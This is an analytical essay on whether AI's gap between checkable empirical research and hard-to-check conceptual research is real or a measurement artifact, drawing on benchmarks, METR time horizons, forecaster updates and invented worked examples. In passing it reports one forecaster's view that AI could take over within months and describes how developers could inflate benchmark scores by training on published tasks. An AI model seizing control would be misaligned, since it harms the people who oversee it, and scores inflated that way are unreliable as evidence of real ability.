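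Ten specialists would then grade each essay without discussing it, which would take 1,800 hours at an hour per rating. Suppose single ratings have a reliability of 0.3 and a standard deviation of two points on a ten-point scale. The difference between the average human and AI scores would then have a margin of error of about 0.4 points, only slightly smaller than the 0.5 or so with three raters per essay. The extra raters matter for the next stage, which depends on the scores of individual essays. If quality had a true correlation of 0.6 with some later outcome, one rater's scores would correlate with that outcome at about 0.33, and the average of ten raters' scores at about 0.54.

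The later outcome would be how well each essay holds up after a year of criticism. The organizers would pay critics to spend equal time on every essay, including those with low scores, just as Kanke ran the experiments that agents had ranked last. Writers could reply. A second panel, which had not seen the scores, would then read each essay with the objections and replies and judge how much of the central argument still held. This panel might share the first one's blind spots, so it should include people who reject the field's usual assumptions. For ten of the topics, the organizers could also choose questions that an unpublished proof or experiment had already answered, as a check that depends on neither panel.

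The organizers would have to set the same criterion for success for everybody before anyone wrote an essay. In Kanke's experiments, agents set their own thresholds for success, and four of them proposed much the same test on one paper. Reviewers thought all four results supported the hypothesis, but only three counted as successes, because the fourth agent had required a difference of eight percentage points instead of five.

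The measure could reasonably pass if, among the 60 ordinary AI essays, the first panel's scores correlate at 0.4 or higher with survival and predict it better than length or fluency does. With 60 essays, a measured correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.59, so the organizers would need to repeat the study before relying heavily on a pass. They would also compare the ordinary AI essays with those the AI judge selected. If the selected essays got higher scores but survived criticism no better, developers could still use the score to compare models, but they should not train on it.

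## How what can be measured biases forecasts of the gap

Until someone runs such a study, forecasters of AI's research ability have to use existing measures. Most of these cover checkable tasks, so almost all the data behind forecasts of the gap come from one side of it.

### Who forecasts what, and from which data

The AI Futures Project, best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, revises its forecasts every few months. In April, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) forecast when an "automated coder" would arrive, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid 2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid 2030. A major reason was METR's time horizons, which both forecasters now thought were doubling faster. Kokotajlo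 also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

In November, the group turned to a harder milestone, a "superhuman AI researcher". A company would rather have this AI and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which they take to mean that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

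A superhuman researcher would need technical skill and research taste, the judgement to choose good questions and experiments. One method used by Lifland and colleagues runs many simulations of AI progress and keeps only those with a 1.7-times speed-up in November. In the median remaining simulation, AI's research taste had already matched a median researcher's by September, and the superhuman researcher arrives in February 2027. Simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid 2028. The simulation method infers taste only indirectly, from METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress, and faster coding could also speed up research. Lifland and colleagues also could not reach strong conclusions about why their earlier model had been so wrong.

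Other forecasters reacted to the same assessment. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Agreement among these forecasters is weaker evidence than it looks, because they were all responding to one heavily redacted document.

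OpenAI's target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028 is a goal rather than a forecast. In September it announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern". The intern can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A company can test this ability with checkable tasks. But a researcher also has to decide which tasks are worth defining, so the intern's success is only limited evidence that OpenAI will reach its 2028 goal.

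Ajeya Cotra is one of the few forecasters to separate technical skill from judgement. In January 2026, she predicted that the best AI would have a 24-hour time horizon on software tasks by the end of the year. When Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours weeks later, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). But she kept her estimate of a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development that year. She thought this would require a surprising amount of progress on "research judgment" and "creativity", and AI still seemed worse than people at both. She had a new measurement of software skill but no comparable one of judgement.

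None of these forecasts gives a date for conceptual research. The closest is Lifland and colleagues' estimate of a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Someone who accepts that estimate expects conceptual research to follow empirical research quickly, perhaps within months. Carlsmith also expects empirical research to come first, but gives no such timetable.

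### How past forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compares 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what happened. He concludes that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

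| What people forecast | Whose forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (coding) score, end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

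FrontierMath is Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Todd had not expected a score of 97% until 2030, and he was more bullish than most. He gives two main reasons for his mistakes. He expected progress, which had sped up in 2024, to slow partway toward the old trend. He also failed to appreciate that, on a steady exponential trend, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%, so low scores made the models look further from success than they were.

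The most aggressive forecast was too fast, but it was closer than many cautious forecasts, which were too slow. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, an estimate they later raised to 75%.

These comparisons have a selection problem of their own, because people can only score a forecast if they can measure the outcome. Nobody can measure, for example, whether AI's philosophy improved as much as forecasters expected. If forecasters underestimate AI progress in general, AI will become good at conceptual research sooner than they expect. If they underestimate it only on checkable tasks, the gap will be wider than they expect. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effects on GDP or employment by now. This fits the second possibility,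 since most jobs include work that is hard to check, but slow adoption by businesses would explain it equally well.

### An example in which the true gap is known

An invented example shows how the choice of test can change the apparent gap. Suppose AI succeeds at 80% of checkable tasks and 30% of uncheckable ones, whatever the field. In empirical research, 70% of tasks are checkable, such as getting an experiment to run. In conceptual research only 10% are, such as confirming that a quotation is accurate. AI's overall success rates are then:

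Empirical research: 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%

Conceptual research: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%

The true gap is 30 percentage points, but other comparisons give different answers:

| What someone compares | Empirical | Conceptual | Apparent gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the tasks in each field | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| A checkable benchmark and an impression of conceptual work | 80% | 30% | 50 points |
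| A checkable benchmark and a narrow conceptual test | 80% | 81% | None |

The 50-point gap comes mostly from the benchmark, which samples only the checkable part of empirical research and so makes AI look 15 points better at the whole field than it is. This bias always inflates the gap if AI is better at checkable tasks. The 50 points are really the difference between two kinds of task. The two fields differ by less because each contains some of both:

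true gap = (70% − 10%) × (80 − 30) = 30 points

The impression can inflate the gap further, because a forecaster with no test to consult may treat the absence of a good score as a sign that AI cannot do the work. If the forecaster guesses 10% instead of 30%, the apparent gap grows to 70 points. A guess can also be too high, since a fluent essay can seem better than it is. Si and colleagues similarly found that AI's research ideas looked better before anyone tried them. But forecasters who extrapolate from data tend to leave out abilities that have no data, as if those abilities were not improving.

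Similarly, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan predicts that AI will take over anything people understand well enough to specify as a task, while people do the work that is essential but hard to formalize. He may be right, but his prediction is close to circular as evidence of a gap in ability. Whenever somebody works out how to specify another part of research, that part goes to AI, so the work left for people will always be hard to measure.

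A narrow conceptual test has the opposite effect. The 81% in the table is an actual result. The top score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index is 73.6, which is 81% of its estimated ceiling of 91. Next to a benchmark score of 80%, this makes AI look equally good at both kinds of research. But the index tests only a few skills, such as judging short objections, and AI could be good at these while failing at most of what a philosopher does. In the example, the test hides the entire real gap of 30 points.

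### Benchmark horizons and work inside companies

Researchers disagree about how much benchmarks overstate AI's ability at real empirical work. In November, Naam compared time horizons from two sources. He extrapolated the first from METR's horizons using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single number that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The second came from records of how AI performs on work inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on September 1, the extrapolated horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

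If these ratios are right, AI is much worse at everyday empirical research than benchmarks suggest, so the gap between its empirical and conceptual ability is smaller than it appears. Naam lists three objections from critics. One is that the index may be a poor way to estimate horizons. This matters most for the 26.7-hour figure, since METR considers even its own direct measurements unreliable above 16 hours. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies. That could explain some of the larger ratios, but not the 33-fold one, which compares the same models.

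The third objection is that some of the tasks people give AI at work are impossible, which can greatly shorten a measured 80% horizon. On the curve in the earlier example of METR's method, a model's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. If nobody could do 19% of the tasks, the model would have to succeed at 0.80/0.81, or 98.8%, of the possible ones to succeed at 80% of them all. That is odds of 80 to 1, which the model achieves only on tasks one-eightieth as long as its 50% horizon for possible tasks. Its measured 80% horizon would therefore be 20 times shorter, although its ability is the same. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would only halve, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the share of impossible tasks, which outsiders do not know.

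OpenAI's other results suggest that something like this is happening. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes would imply a 50% horizon of about 48 minutes on the same curve, but OpenAI's agents completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so they must fail at short tasks more often than the curve predicts. Impossible or unclear requests would cause this, but so would carelessness by the agents.

Another part of the difference may come from whose speed the human times reflect. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's finding that engineers who maintained a codebase completed tasks in it 5 to 18 times as fast as the people METR paid to set its human times. If OpenAI's estimates assume a person who knows the project, OpenAI would record a much shorter time than METR for the same task. That would reduce the 33-fold difference to between 2-fold and 7-fold.

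The ratios therefore probably overstate the problem, but benchmarks still seem to make AI look more capable than it is. Witkin notes that none of the models in METR's original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of its tasks, which most resembled real work. One reader replied that some critics had expected the exponential trend to be limited to software, and that METR's later study of other fields had probably proved them wrong. Both points can be true, because AI can improve at a similar rate on neat and messy tasks while remaining much worse at the messy ones.

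However, a forecaster who corrects only the empirical scores will make a new mistake, because rating a short objection is at least as different from a philosopher's daily work as a benchmark task is from an engineer's. No company has published internal horizons for conceptual research, so nobody knows how much to correct the conceptual scores.

### Scales without equal steps

Even accurate scores show the size of the gap only if they are on a suitable scale. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like those of the Celsius scale, where each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. If one student scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but it would be absurd to conclude that they are 50% better.

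Time horizon data do not determine whether each added hour or each doubling is an equal step in ability. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, had one of about 12. If every hour were an equal step, this improvement would be larger than all previous AI progress combined. On a logarithmic scale, it is slightly more than one doubling.

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this problem by assuming that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. On a typical benchmark, a rise from 27% to 50% and a rise from 73% to 88% then each count as one unit. But Lewis points out that other curves would fit the scores about as well and would give these rises different sizes on the index. The choice of benchmarks also affects the trend, because designers favor tasks that distinguish between current models. METR, for instance, mostly makes tasks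 that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in one or two years.

A forecaster therefore can't get the size of the gap by subtracting a model's LMCA correlation from its time horizon. Putting both fields on a single scale only partly solves this. In the invented example, AI succeeds at 65% of empirical tasks and 35% of conceptual ones, a gap of 30 percentage points. Suppose each project consists of ten tasks, in the same mix as its field, and fails if any one of them fails. AI then completes 0.8⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.6%, of empirical projects and 0.8 × 0.3⁹, or about 0.002%, of conceptual ones. The gap is now less than one percentage point, but AI is about 360 times as likely to complete an empirical project as a conceptual one. These figures are all correct but measure different things, so a forecaster can make the gap look huge or trivial by choosing which one to report.

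The same time horizon may also cover different shares of the work in different fields. Cotra suggests in a post for Planned Obsolescence that most software projects that take many months are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks. A team of agents with an 80-hour horizon might therefore make progress on a project of any size. By contrast, a mathematician who spends a year on a hard conjecture before a breakthrough may have done a single year-long task. If conceptual research has more problems like that, a 100-hour horizon would let AI do more of the work in software than in philosophy, and a forecast that treats the two horizons as equal would underestimate the gap.

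A measure that did not favor checkable tasks would help, and one candidate is a language model's loss (its error at predicting text) after pretraining and before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the loss of Anthropic's models over time to help companies agree when to slow down. Because this loss is measured before further training, developers cannot improve it by later training a model to pass coding tests, but it also leaves out the stage of training most likely to make AI better at one kind of research than the other. Lewis compares the loss to a person's reaction time, which is related to intelligence but does not rise or fall in step with it.

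Rankings avoid most of these problems. If a test is reasonably valid, a higher score usually means a better model, even if nobody can tell how much better. Forecasters can therefore ask when AI matches a specialist in each field and measure the gap in months. This works for dates that have already passed, but to predict a future date, forecasters still have to extend a trend whose shape depends on the scale they chose.

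### Mathematics as a control case

Empirical research uses experiments, unlike conceptual research, and its results are usually easier to check. Mathematics helps to separate these two differences because mathematicians rely on reasoning, as philosophers do, but can check their results.

In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

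Almost nobody expected AI to make such fast progress on open problems in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an important open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054. AI solved one of those problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between AI's ability to answer hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and its ability to have new insights.

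Forecasters could make the same mistake about conceptual research. A common reason to expect AI to be bad at it is that AI lacks original ideas, or cannot reason for long without experimental feedback. Mathematics is strong evidence that AI has both abilities when somebody supplies a good question and a way to check the answer. The results in other fields fit this pattern:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
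|---|---|---|
| **Uses experiments** | NanoGPT speedrun: the best agent closed 82% of the gap to the human record | Papers on unpublished questions: clear rejections |
| **Uses reasoning alone** | Riemann hypothesis: proved | Judging philosophical arguments: models did worse than people |

In both rows, AI does much better on the work that is easy to check. Whether the work uses experiments seems to matter less. But an easy check does not guarantee that AI will do well. Agents did badly on Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, even though it had an automatic score. In January, METR reported that AI's time horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software or mathematics, partly because models were bad at perceiving what was on the screen.

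Mathematics is also an imperfect stand-in for philosophy. The Riemann hypothesis had been famous for more than a century, so nobody had to decide whether it was worth proving. A computer could also verify the proof, which made it acceptable even though no person could read its 17.4 million lines. An argument of that length about free will would be useless, because people would have to read it to know whether it was any good.

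### Why part of the gap is probably real

Developers tend to train models on the same kinds of task that testers can score, because automatic checking is useful to both. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to this method. The method is harder to use when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction.

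Training on checkable tasks differs from the other biases because it makes AI better at those tasks, which can widen the true gap. In the invented example, suppose training raises success on checkable tasks from 80% to 95% and leaves uncheckable tasks at 30%. Success rises to 75.5% at empirical research but only to 36.5% at conceptual research. The true gap grows from 30 points to 39, and the gap between the benchmark and the impression grows from 50 to 65. Someone who followed the benchmark would be right that the gap was growing but would overestimate its size.

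Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides some evidence that training has this effect. Epoch examined four measures of AI progress and found strong evidence of acceleration in three: its own index, METR's time horizons and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. The acceleration coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which think at length before they answer and which developers train more heavily with reinforcement learning. Reasoning models' scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. Epoch cautions that the three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify and developers have deliberately tried to improve their models. Progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

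The fourth measure showed no acceleration. It uses WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. A program scores these tasks too, so ease of checking cannot explain the difference. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on this kind of setting. If so, acceleration depends on whether developers train on a kind of task, and ease of checking only makes them more likely to do so. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

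Narrow training can also raise a score more than the ability it is meant to measure. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR has published descriptions of many of the tasks behind its time horizons. Most of the tasks that take people 1.5 to 3.5 hours are cybersecurity challenges or machine learning engineering. A developer could create practice data for exactly these tasks or buy it from a vendor, and OpenAI has openly targeted both skills. The model would get better at those tasks, but a forecaster might wrongly assume that it had improved equally at all tasks of that length. This part of the gap is a measurement error, even though it results from training.

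### The best case on each side

The best argument that the gap is real starts with how developers train AI. Reinforcement learning needs a reliable score, which conceptual research rarely provides, and developers have spent several years investing heavily in tasks that do provide one. We should therefore expect a large difference in ability. The limited direct evidence also suggests a gap. Cooper and colleagues found that the extra reasoning that helps models so much in mathematics barely improved their judgement of arguments, at least in 2025. Agents doing conceptual research also have no equivalent of a proof checker. A mathematical agent can discard a thousand bad proofs without anyone reading them, while a philosophical agent has to rely on its own judgement to notice that an argument has failed. Judgement is the skill that models have most often lacked in open-ended tests.

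The best argument that the gap is mostly due to measurement is that people do badly at conceptual work too. Suppose human specialists succeed at 95% of checkable tasks and only 40% of uncheckable ones. In the invented example, they would then succeed at 78.5% of empirical tasks and 45.5% of conceptual ones. AI's 65% on empirical tasks would be 83% of the human level, and its 35% on conceptual tasks would be 77%. The gap would shrink from 30 points to 6, because most of it came from conceptual work being hard for everybody. Real specialists may well be this unreliable. NeurIPS committees disagreed about which papers were best, and the experts in Wen and colleagues' study did no better than chance at predicting which research ideas would work. Forecasters who compare AI's philosophy with an ideal, but its coding with an ordinary engineer's, will find a gap even if none exists.

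Mathematics supports this side too. AI turned out to be better at mathematical discovery than most experts apparently thought before 2026, when they could still argue that it was good only at exercises. Mathematics is the part of abstract reasoning where people could test that view, and it would be a strange coincidence if AI were capable only where people can check its work.

It is harder to explain by measurement alone why models did worse than people when METR had both rate philosophical arguments. People and models did the same task on the same scale, so neither a missing human baseline nor a mismatch of units can explain the result. The people may have known the rubric better, and rating arguments is only a small part of conceptual research. But if AI were as good at conceptual work as it is at mathematics, one would expect it to do well on such a short, self-contained task. The case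 for a real gap is complicated by the fact that agents also fail at open-ended empirical research. Poor judgement would then hold AI back in both fields, and the gap between them would depend on how much of each field's work can be done without good judgement.
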